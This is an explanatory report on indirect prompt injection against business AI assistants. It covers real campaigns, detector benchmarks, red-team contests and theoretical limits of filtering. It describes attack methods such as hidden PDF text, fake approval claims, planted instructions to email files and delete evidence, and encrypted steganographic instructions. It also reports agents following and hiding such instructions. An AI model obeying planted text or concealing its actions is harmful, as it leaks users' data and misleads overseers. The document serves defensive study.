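Real thefts could succeed more often than this, because the sample was mostly crude commands that people had published, and Ye and colleagues found that success depends heavily on how the text sounds. Enquiry forms also tend to supply plain text, the format in which models followed the instructions most often. But real thefts could also succeed less often, because the models in this test had no tools and only had to change a summary. An agent that follows an odd instruction about style may still refuse to email customer records to a stranger.

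### Companies that want an assistant to remember them

In a study Microsoft published in early 2026, businesses were trying to influence AI assistants' recommendations. They put links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and some links also arrived by email. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a request already typed in. The request is to summarize the page and then remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this in its memory, it may favour the company in later, unrelated conversations.

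Every case involved a real business, including one security vendor. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, where biased advice can do serious harm. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons and are marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

This differs from the attacks on forms and documents because the instruction arrives as the user's own request, after a click. Microsoft counted prompts but did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the text. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier in Copilot. The study is still good evidence about motive, because ordinary marketing departments adopted the technique once it was available as a button, without waiting for proof that it worked.

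### Phishing emails and tools for sale

Criminals have begun planting instructions for AI systems in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that Barracuda analysed in October. The sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. The message included the password to its protected attachment, so that the recipient could open the file but a security scanner could not.

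The email also contained hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might still describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary. In another example from Barracuda, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details.

These attacks can work even on an assistant that has no way to send data out, because it only has to mislead its user, who then opens the file or pays the wrong account. Adding a hidden paragraph to a phishing email takes almost no effort, so its presence doesn't show that it works. Barracuda did not say how many people received the emails, and it reported no case of an assistant obeying one.

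Proofpoint found tools on criminal forums that are closer to data theft. Sellers offered generators for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted instructions, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that some of the PDFs contained instructions for an agent to stop its current task and email spreadsheet files to the attacker. A calendar invitation contained instructions to upload information and then delete the evidence of the instruction.

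A criminal who bought the PDF generator could share its output with a company the way the steel supplier shares its price sheet. An agent might not then send the spreadsheets. Proofpoint considered the methods experimental and was unsure how consistently agents would follow the hidden text. The asking price is also not evidence that anyone has bought the generator or that buyers got something useful.

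Yaniv Miron, a researcher at Proofpoint, acknowledged that most reporting on prompt injection comes from research and speculation, and little from observed exploitation. He expects that to change and warns defenders not to become complacent in the meantime. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026, updated in November) notes that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation. Both companies sell email security, but Proofpoint's caution about its own findings makes those findings more credible.

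### Why a theft could go unnoticed

Vendors have said they know of no exploitation of several flaws. Microsoft marked ShareLeak as not exploited and confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Each such statement covers only one flaw, and it is stronger evidence when the attack leaves an unusual trace. EchoLeak sent image requests through a Teams service to an outside address, which Microsoft could in principle look for on its own servers. ShareLeak used ordinary Outlook emails, which are much harder to distinguish from an agent's normal work.

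A lack of public reports is stronger evidence that thefts are rare if victims are more likely to notice and report them. Suppose that victims notice and publicly report each theft with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance of no reports after *N* thefts is then (1 − *d*)^*N*. If *d* is 20%, the chance of no reports after 14 thefts is only about 4%, so a lack of reports would suggest that thefts are rare. If *d* is 1%, the chance is 37% after 100 thefts and still about 5% after 300. Nobody knows the true value of *d*, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

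A criminal who wants a ransom has to tell the victim about the theft, and a stolen customer list may turn up for sale, but a competitor who wants one price list has good reason to keep quiet. The lack of a documented case is therefore better evidence against large-scale extortion than against theft by a competitor.

Theft of the price list would leave little that looks unusual in the oven company's logs. If the provider's servers had sent the data, as in ShadowLeak, the request would not appear in those logs.

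Even a complete log of tool calls would show only that the assistant ran two queries and sent an email on Thursday, not which of the thirty-one messages prompted it to. Underhill advises companies to also log the sources of the content an agent reads. Investigators could then establish that Monday's message was in the context window when the email went out, but not that it caused the email. The window also held the thirty other messages and the representative's request, any of which might have influenced the model.

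To find the cause, investigators could repeat the task many times, with and without the suspect message, using fake tools so that no data gets out. If the assistant sent out the price list in 40 of 100 runs with the message and in none of 100 without it, the message would almost certainly be responsible. A single repeat would prove little, since models can respond differently to the same text.

This test requires the exact contents of the context window, and a company may be reluctant to store thousands of these because each is another copy of its customers' data. It also requires the same model, which the vendor may have replaced. The planted text may also be gone. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions they had found in visible or hidden page elements had disappeared, some because a listing had closed or a form had changed. An attacker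 who can edit a shared document can also remove an instruction on purpose, and investigators will then find only an ordinary price sheet unless the service keeps old versions.

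## Experiments on inspecting text before the model reads it

Tracing a theft back to a planted instruction is hard, so a company has good reason to check or clean incoming text before it enters a model's context window. Simple rules can secure a form field that expects a date. Free text needs a detector, which is a program, often itself a model, that labels text as containing a planted instruction or not. The best detectors find more than 99% of the attacks in one large stored collection, but people who can keep revising an attack get past almost every detector that researchers have tested this way.

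### Limits on fields

The oven company's server can accept only a real date in the delivery box and only one of five listed answers in the kitchen-type box. The server has to make these checks because an attacker can switch off checks that run in the browser. An attacker can't enter an instruction in a box that accepts only five answers, so this is the most dependable inspection available. It can't protect the message box, which has to accept free text.

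Limits on length help less, since the text in ForcedLeak was only about 400 characters long. An assistant that opens a lead also tends to read all of its fields together, so an attacker can use the whole record, and limiting one field does little if another allows long text.

### Text that people can't see

A program can delete invisible characters, such as the Unicode tags that Rehberger warned Microsoft about, by comparing each character with a list. English enquiries lose nothing from this, but Persian and some Indian languages use a few invisible characters to control how letters join, so the list must exclude those. This method doesn't catch white text on a white page, because that text is made of ordinary letters.

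Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested how assistants handle text that is in a file but not on the page. He made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical when printed, with five problems and an optional challenge. In the second version, the PDF's text layer, which software reads instead of the page, also contained a sixth problem and some odder additions, including a request for the assistant to identify its maker and version. Howard gave each version to Claude and Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet.

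Claude and Codex solved only the visible problems in the first version of the file. In the second, both also solved the sixth problem, even though Claude noted that it wasn't on the printed page and Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions. Neither visibly complied with the odder requests.

Howard ran each combination once, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often. It is useful because it shows what kind of text can get through. The sixth problem looked just like the other five, and a detector that searches for commands to an AI would not have flagged it. The questions that Noma planted in ForcedLeak worked much the same way.

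Comparing the visible page with the extracted text would have caught the hidden instruction. Software can turn each page into an image, read the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and look for passages that appear only in the extracted text. This check doesn't depend on what the passages mean, but it raises false alarms because image descriptions for blind readers, comments and tracked deletions can also be in the extracted text without being visible on the page, and OCR makes mistakes. A company could instead give the model only the OCR text, which removes everything hidden but also loses the image descriptions. Neither method catches a visible instruction, and a web form has no printed page to compare.

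### How detectors work

The simplest detector searches for known phrases, as Khodayari and colleagues did across the web. Restaurant owners seldom write about prompt injection, so the oven company would get fewer false alarms than Khodayari and colleagues did. But an attacker can avoid detection by choosing other words.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 are trained detectors. Their developers collect harmless texts and known attacks, label them, and train a model to tell the two apart. Many such detectors are small, so they run quickly and need little compute. The detector gives each new text a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to block. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the detector flags.

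A company can instead ask a second large model to judge whether a text contains a planted instruction. This model can take account of meaning and context, but it costs more per text, and an attacker can write instructions for it too. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts found in March that contained hidden notes meant to influence the AI checking them for malicious code.

TaskTracker, another kind of detector, records a model's internal activations before and after it reads an email, and a simple classifier checks whether the difference looks like the effect of a new task. This model needs no tools, so it can't send anything even if an instruction fools it.

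Other defences change the text without deciding whether it is malicious. A model can rewrite each enquiry and pass only the new version to the assistant. This may destroy an attack that depends on exact characters, but a faithful paraphrase will keep any malicious request. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, had a model paraphrase successful attacks and give them new goals. The paraphrases made GPT-4o upload a file in 28% of cases and delete a calendar entry in 45%. A defensive rewrite should do better, because these paraphrases were meant to preserve the attacks, whereas a company would tell its rewriter to drop any instructions.

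In 2024, Microsoft researchers proposed spotlighting, which marks untrusted text but leaves it in place. In the version that Abdelnabi and colleagues used, software puts random delimiters around each email, replaces every space with a short random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text that looks like this. An attacker who doesn't know the string can't convincingly fake the end of the marked text. But the model still reads the attacker's instructions, so the defence works only if the model follows the warning. One of the two models in their tests, Phi-3, seemed unable to handle the unusual formatting when the context window held many emails.

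### Results on stored attacks

LLMail-Inject was a public contest that Microsoft ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Contestants wrote emails meant to make an AI assistant send an unauthorised email. After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on every contest email that had triggered the assistant's email tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. They measured false alarms on 1,000 real work emails from the energy company Enron.

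| Detector | Phase 1 attacks found | Phase 2 attacks found | Harmless Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields (two versions) | 60–68% | 43–49% | 0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76% | 90% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| A large model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| All combined | 99.8% | Not reported | 10.0% |

(The detection tests used strict thresholds and the Enron test used those from the contest, so the columns may not match exactly.)

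Prompt Shields, a commercial product, flagged none of the Enron emails but missed 32–40% of the Phase 1 attacks and more than half of the later ones. The judge missed very few attacks but flagged one harmless email in twenty. Work emails contain many instructions, such as requests to send a report or forward a message. Many of the contest attacks read like ordinary office correspondence, so a detector that examines only the text has little basis for telling them apart from harmless emails.

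Detectors do better on older tests. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of attacks on agents, has 629 test cases built from a few templates, and only 8% of its attacks succeed when the agent is protected by a simple detector. LLMail-Inject is a harder test because hundreds of people wrote its emails, knowing which defences they had to beat. For the same reason, its results may overstate the chance that a criminal's first attempt would succeed.

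Combining detectors helped, though less than their separate results might suggest. In Phase 1, the first version of Prompt Shields missed 39.6% of attacks, the two TaskTrackers 23.9% and 11.9%, and the judge 0.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all four would have missed about 0.007% of the emails, or roughly two of the 25,323. All four actually missed 0.2%, or about 50. The two versions of TaskTracker can be expected to make similar mistakes, but an email that one kind of detector misses also seems more likely to get past another.

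#### A million submissions

Planted instructions are rare, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than it catches attacks. If a large company receives 1,000,000 form submissions a year and 20 are malicious, a detector that finds 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts would catch 19 attacks and flag about 5,000 harmless submissions. None of the detectors in the table achieved both of those rates.

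- Attacks caught: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- Attacks that pass: 1
- False alarms: 999,980 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

About one alarm in 264 is real. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 167 hours. An employee who has just dismissed 200 harmless enquiries may well dismiss the next one too. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.002% for half the alarms to be real.

With the judge's 5% false-positive rate, the company would get 50,000 false alarms. Prompt Shields would let about six to eight of the 20 attacks through. Its false alarms are harder to predict, because a detector that flags none of 1,000 emails could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alarms here.

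Instead of investigating every alarm, the company can keep flagged submissions away from the assistant and have staff answer them, as they answered all submissions before the assistant arrived. Handling 0.5% of enquiries by hand takes little work, and customers still get an answer when the alarm is false. This works less well for a long contract that somebody needs the assistant to analyse, and it doesn't stop the one attack that passes inspection.

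### When attackers can revise their work

Attackers can revise their attacks in response to the particular defence they face, which tests on stored attacks don't capture. The live part of LLMail-Inject tested these adaptive attacks, with 839 participants and 461,640 submissions.

In the first phase, the organisers combined two models, four tasks and five defences to make 40 challenges. In the task closest to the theft from the oven company, the assistant searched a mailbox for emails about a budget. The attacker's email had to turn up in the search, get past the defence, and make the assistant send out a profit forecast from a different email. Contestants knew how each defence worked. They couldn't see the assistant's answers, but after every submission they learned which stages it had passed, and there was no penalty for failing.

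Of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase, 0.8% succeeded. 180,000 reached the assistant undetected, 7,200 of those triggered the email tool, and 3,000 of these had the right recipient and content. The assistant also called the tool for 34,000 of the 183,000 submissions that the defences did detect, or 19%, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that wording an instruction mildly enough to evade a detector also makes the model less likely to act on it. This is probably right, although part of the gap exists because some undetected submissions were harmless texts that contestants had sent to probe the defences.

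The defences look much weaker when counting successful teams instead of successful submissions. On the budget task with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams eventually beat Prompt Shields, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the judge. Even with every defence running at once, 17% succeeded. Across all four tasks, successful teams made an average of 89 failed submissions before first beating Prompt Shields, 159 before beating TaskTracker and 506 before beating the judge. These averages exclude teams that gave up, and the number of failed submissions varied enormously between teams.

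For the second phase, the organisers updated Prompt Shields and TaskTracker, rewrote the judge's instructions, and strengthened the warnings to the assistant. They also removed role tags and similar markers, and added a blocklist that caught paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is the most encouraging result for inspection so far, but the phase lasted only five weeks, and because the organisers made all the changes at once, they can't tell which ones mattered. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method to avoid this problem by isolating one variable at a time, and applies it to 14 models.

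#### Twenty tries

Many teams could succeed even though few submissions did, because each team could try repeatedly. If each try has a 5% chance of passing a detector, the chance that at least one of 20 tries passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 45 tries, the chance rises to about 90%.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, but real tries often aren't. Most detectors give the same text the same label every time, so sending one text 20 times is no better than sending it once. An attacker's chance of success will be higher than 64% if they learn from each failure, and lower if they keep adjusting the same bad idea.

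A theft succeeds only if the instruction passes the detector and the model then obeys it. If 5% of instructions pass and the model obeys 10% of those, each try has a 0.5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 20 tries and reaches 50% after about 139.

Failed attempts can warn the company. An attacker whose attempts each have a 5% chance of passing sets off an average of 19 alarms before the first success. A company that counts alarms by sender, or notices a sudden rise in them, might spot the attacker before any attempt gets through. This only works if the attacker practises on the company's own form.

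### Twelve defences under attack

Attackers can often practise on a system other than their target. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked 12 published defences. Ten were at least partly meant to stop prompt injection. The other two dealt with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model misbehave.

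The researchers attacked each defence with whichever of several automated methods seemed most promising. Each method ran as a loop in which a program proposed an attack, scored the result, and used the score to propose a better one. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

Spotlighting held the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted) to as little as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The reported rate for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, was 2%. Both results were completely different under adaptive attacks.

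| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model itself to resist | 96% |
| Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor | Label text before the model reads it | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Labels text before the model reads it | 71% |
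| MELON | Repeats the task without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

These percentages are far higher than the 0.8% in LLMail-Inject partly because they measure how often a long search eventually found a working attack, while the 0.8% is the success rate across all submissions, including the failed ones along the way. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power and gave their search program the detector's exact score after each attempt. A stranger filling in the oven company's form sees neither the detector's score nor its decision.

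Real attackers could have that advantage too, since only Model Armor, of the four detectors, is proprietary. Anyone can run a published detector, read its scores, and revise an attack in private until it passes. The company would then receive only the finished attack, in a single enquiry, without any warning. A detector that only its owner can run is harder to practise on, but Model Armor's result shows that keeping a detector private isn't enough if an attacker can query it.

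On a selection of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time. The contestants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and at least 123 on the detectors.

Many of the texts that evaded the detectors contained nothing obviously hostile and presented the harmful action as a routine step in the user's task. A detector could flag such texts only by also flagging many harmless ones, the same problem that arose with the Enron emails. EchoLeak's email evaded a Microsoft detector, which shows that commercial products outside the laboratory can also miss such texts.

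Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors didn't stop their attacks, which seems to conflict with the second phase of LLMail-Inject. The attackers' resources probably explain most of the difference, since the LLMail-Inject contestants had five weeks and saw only which stages they had passed. Combining several defences can still make an attack considerably harder, which may be enough to deter many criminals. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a way to block unsophisticated attacks with few resources. Experiments can't establish that no successful attack exists, which is one reason other researchers have looked for proofs about what filters can do.

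### Competitions against the models themselves

If an instruction passes every check, the model may still ignore it. Several public competitions have measured how well models resist such instructions by inviting people to attack agents, usually with no separate detector. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025 on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan, with 22 models from eight developers. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, about 60,000 of them successful, but they could attack the agents in direct conversation as well as through planted text.

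A later Gray Swan competition covered only indirect attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools, as the oven company's assistant does, were the most vulnerable group, with an attack success rate of 4.8%.

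These rates underestimate theft because they count only attacks that the model also hid, and a company loses its data whether or not the assistant mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid only 24% of its harmful actions, so it must have carried them out in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate.

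In other ways the rates are too high, because contestants could read the conversation up to that point and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. A stranger filling in an enquiry form has to guess both. Given the contestants' advantages, Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

Contestants kept finding successful attacks on every model at a fairly steady rate. Their attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 44 stored attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, whereas attacks that had worked on the weakest models almost never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses therefore does best to practise on a strong one.

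Gray Swan has repeated the competition throughout 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer Reflection, Gray Swan has also begun a three-week bug bounty that pays for successful indirect attacks on agents as companies deploy them. That should answer one objection to the earlier rounds, since a deployed agent includes any detectors and limits its maker has added.

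### What the newest models resist

Models have improved a good deal since those competitions began. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 5.5, reported results similar to or better than Claude Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it covered. Anthropic also warned in the card that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so it failed about one time in 35 when the instruction came from outside content.

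Independent tests with harder attacks produce higher failure rates. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests attacks on agents doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon 2.4% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 7.6%, Claude Fable 5.2 10.0% and Grok 4.5 91.4%. The rate for the newer Grok 4.7 was 33.3%, so a single update can make a large difference. PromptArmor sells security services and built the attacks to succeed against leading models, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute rates. The order of the top models is still uncertain because the percentages and margins of error fit about 210 runs per model, which would mean that Gemini 4 Carbon failed in five and GPT-6 Astra in 16.

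Replaying the LLMail-Inject attacks also showed the risk of choosing a model by its benchmark score. GPT-5 failed at most 0.2% of the time on older agent benchmarks, but 22.8% of the stored contest attacks worked on it, though nobody had adapted them to it. Meta SecAlign's failure rate was under 5% on the benchmarks and 32% on the contest attacks. Later models did better against new attacks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model write 500 in the style of the contest winners, 2% worked on GPT-5.2 and 18% on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

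A single percentage also leaves out the effect of repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In one restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

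If those attempts had been independent, a 17.8% chance per try would have produced a 98% chance of success after 20 tries. The actual success rate was still below 80% after 200. Most likely, some of the test tasks were easy to attack and others almost impossible, so further attempts on the hard ones achieved little. The average would then understate the risk to a company whose task is one of the easy ones.

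### Why a model's score differs from a detector's

GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% and the hypothetical detector's 95% describe different kinds of success. A detector succeeds by flagging a text, which then never reaches the assistant, while a model succeeds by reading the text without following its instructions. If a detector misses an instruction, the model may still not follow it, but if the model fails, the harmful action follows at once unless another control blocks it.

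A detector's score also means little without its false-positive rate. A model makes the equivalent mistake when it ignores a request it should have acted on, such as a customer asking for a brochure, and a resistance score doesn't measure how often that happens. A model that was useless for answering enquiries could still score 100% by refusing every request in them.

The model has one advantage over a detector that reads only the enquiry, because it also has its user's request. It can compare a proposed action with that request, and so distinguish sending a brochure, which fits what the representative asked for, from sending other customers' prices, which doesn't. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest giving detectors the user's task and the proposed action along with the text, so that they can make the same comparison.

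Models are less useful for warning users about attacks. In Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, one of twelve assistants obeyed hidden text on a web page and three warned the user about it. The other eight did neither, so their users never learned of the attempted manipulation. An oven company that relied on such an assistant could receive planted instructions every week and not know it. A detector would at least record the ones it caught.

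The two defences are worth having together. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and the model follows 2.87% of those it reads, about one attack in 700 succeeds, provided that the two kinds of failure are unrelated. The LLMail-Inject results suggest that the true success rate could be lower when attackers have to tone down their wording to evade the detector. It could also be much higher, because the texts that evaded the detectors in the tests by Nasr and colleagues looked like a normal part of the user's task, which also makes a model more likely to follow them.

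## What theory says about the limits of inspection

Every detector in those experiments missed some attacks, and a better one might miss fewer. Several researchers argue that no check of the text alone can ever stop every planted instruction while letting every harmless text through. Some offer mathematical proofs, but these rest on assumptions that don't fit a sales assistant well, and the strongest argument needs almost no mathematics.

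### The same words in a different task

A customer might type "Please forward this to accounts" into the oven company's enquiry form. The assistant should forward the message if the representative has asked it to pass enquiries to the right department, but not if she has asked only for a summary. A detector that reads only the customer's words must give the same answer in both cases, so if it is used to decide whether the assistant may act on them, it will be wrong in one.

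Databases avoid this problem by using parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the input. If a stranger fills in a surname box with a command to delete all the leads, the database only searches for that text as a surname. Nobody has to judge whether the input looks malicious. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equally reliable fix.

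The database also has a simpler task, because it never needs to follow instructions entered as a surname. The oven company wants its assistant to act on some parts of an enquiry, such as a request for a brochure. Even if a model could always distinguish a stranger's words from the company's, it would still have to determine which of the stranger's requests to grant.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that a standard model can't reliably tell trusted text from untrusted text. It turns the word "send" into the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in guessing the source from these numbers is ½(1 − *TV*). *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 when both kinds of text produce the same numbers equally often, and 1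 when they never produce the same numbers. Any overlap therefore makes some errors unavoidable. But in the model's deeper layers, where context also shapes the numbers, they assume the overlap instead of proving it.

Their main theorem concerns a narrower property than its title suggests. A model has this property if its decisions about tools never change when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, however worded, would also have it. The theorem doesn't cover systems in which separate software decides which tool calls to allow. It adds some support to David C's view but doesn't settle how well a model can resist instructions planted by strangers.

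*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves a result closer to the example of the forwarded enquiry. Suppose someone writes to ask for the trade price list and says that the sales manager has approved the request. The assistant can't check whether this is true, so it must send the list with the same probability *p* either way. Its probability of error is *p* when the claim is false and 1 − *p* when it is true, and these always add up to 1. With *p* at 0.1, the assistant gives the list to one liar in ten and turns away nine honest customers in ten. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly compares recognising a well-developed attack to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

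This theorem is correct, but it applies only where the assistant can't tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that every deployment has such cases, and they note that a trusted check can remove them. For example, if the sales manager records approvals in the CRM, the assistant can look there. The sum also counts both mistakes equally, which the company wouldn't, because an honest customer whom the assistant turns away can telephone, but nobody can take back a leaked price list. The company could therefore set *p* to zero for price lists and accept some extra calls.

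A model that sees the user's request may still fail to use it well. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Detectors that saw only the email did little better than chance at telling the versions apart. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, saw the user's request as well. It sent a reply in over 97% of cases when the user had authorised one, but also in about half of cases when the user had asked it only to read or summarise emails.

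A program then wrote and revised emails containing false evidence of the user's approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, usually within a few tries, compared with under 1% for the original emails. An assistant could have discovered that many of these claims were false, for instance by looking in the user's sent mail. The result is therefore stronger evidence that an agent easily accepts claims it hasn't checked than that checking is impossible.

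### What a program will do

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply the theory of computation to filters for language models. People can give a model a program or step-by-step instructions, so a filter that judges text by its meaning must sometimes predict what a program would do. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

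For any harmless program X, someone can write a new program that runs X and then emails the customer list to a stranger. The new program leaks the list only if X finishes. A filter that was always right about such programs could therefore be used to determine, for every X, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so no such filter can exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Proving the program safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November.

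Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and accept texts of limited length. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, show that a perfect filter always exists for texts up to a fixed length, because it could be a list of the forbidden ones. Nobody could write that list for a free-text box. The Description field in ForcedLeak held 42,000 characters, and with 100 possible characters in each place there are 10^84,000 ways to fill it. Pérez-Acle proves a similar result for programs that may run only for a fixed number of steps. A checker can always get the right answer, but for some programs it will need nearly as many steps as the limit allows.

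These theorems concern the worst case and don't show how often a filter will fail. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that difficult cases were rare unless someone deliberately constructed them. Amer and colleagues add that such proofs assume a reader that carries out any program exactly and has unlimited time and memory, and that an agent reading documents isn't one. A real assistant that received an enquiry containing an endless calculation would give up or get it wrong. Undecidability is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfect filter for all programs, but it has little bearing on whether a filter can catch a 400-character message that asks for other customers' email addresses.

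#### Harmless parts that combine

Glukhov and colleagues also describe what they call mosaic prompts. A user who wants a malicious program asks for its parts in separate conversations, then puts them together. Each part is harmless and has ordinary uses, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time finds nothing to block. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this works only for someone who already knows how the parts fit together.

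An attacker could likewise divide an instruction among several fields of a form, or among several enquiries, so that no single piece looks suspicious. The pieces only have an effect if they come together in the assistant's context window, so the company, unlike the filter in a mosaic attack, can check the whole record, or everything about to enter the window, at once. It loses this advantage if it checks each field separately.

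### A filter weaker than the model

Most filters are faster and cheaper than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, every filter of this kind fails. Their proof hides an instruction in the word choices of an innocent-looking message. A person who opens with "Hello" instead of "Good morning" has made a choice that could stand for a 0 or a 1, and a long message contains many such choices. The proof goes roughly as follows:

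1. A simple program writes varied, innocent messages and uses random numbers to choose the words.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, which makes it look like random numbers.
3. The attacker makes the key the answer to a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve.
4. The attacker runs the message-writing program with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in place of its random numbers. The result reads like any other innocent message.
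5. The model works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

A filter that doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell this message from an innocent one, so it must pass both or block both.

The puzzle is to calculate *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, which means squaring the number *r* *t* times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help. The attacker chose the primes and can use them to shorten the calculation. If *t* is a billion and *n* has about 600 digits, the attacker needs only a few thousand steps.

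The proof is sound if such puzzles exist, as most cryptographers assume. But it shows only that some model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues had to design one that decodes hidden messages. An ordinary assistant would read the message as a question about ovens and answer it. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. That is a fair reason for caution, but not evidence about the assistants that companies use now.

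The theorem also doesn't cover a filter as strong as the model, because such a filter could solve the puzzle itself. Ball and colleagues set this case aside because a company could use such a filter in place of the model, and would then have to make sure the filter was trustworthy. This makes sense in their setting, where nobody trusts the model. But the oven company trusts its model and distrusts the people who fill in the form, so it could reasonably use a second copy of the model as a detector. A text that fooled one copy might well fool the other, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a detector. Ball and colleagues do prove versions that defeat stronger filters, but in those the model uses cryptographic keys to cooperate with the attacker.

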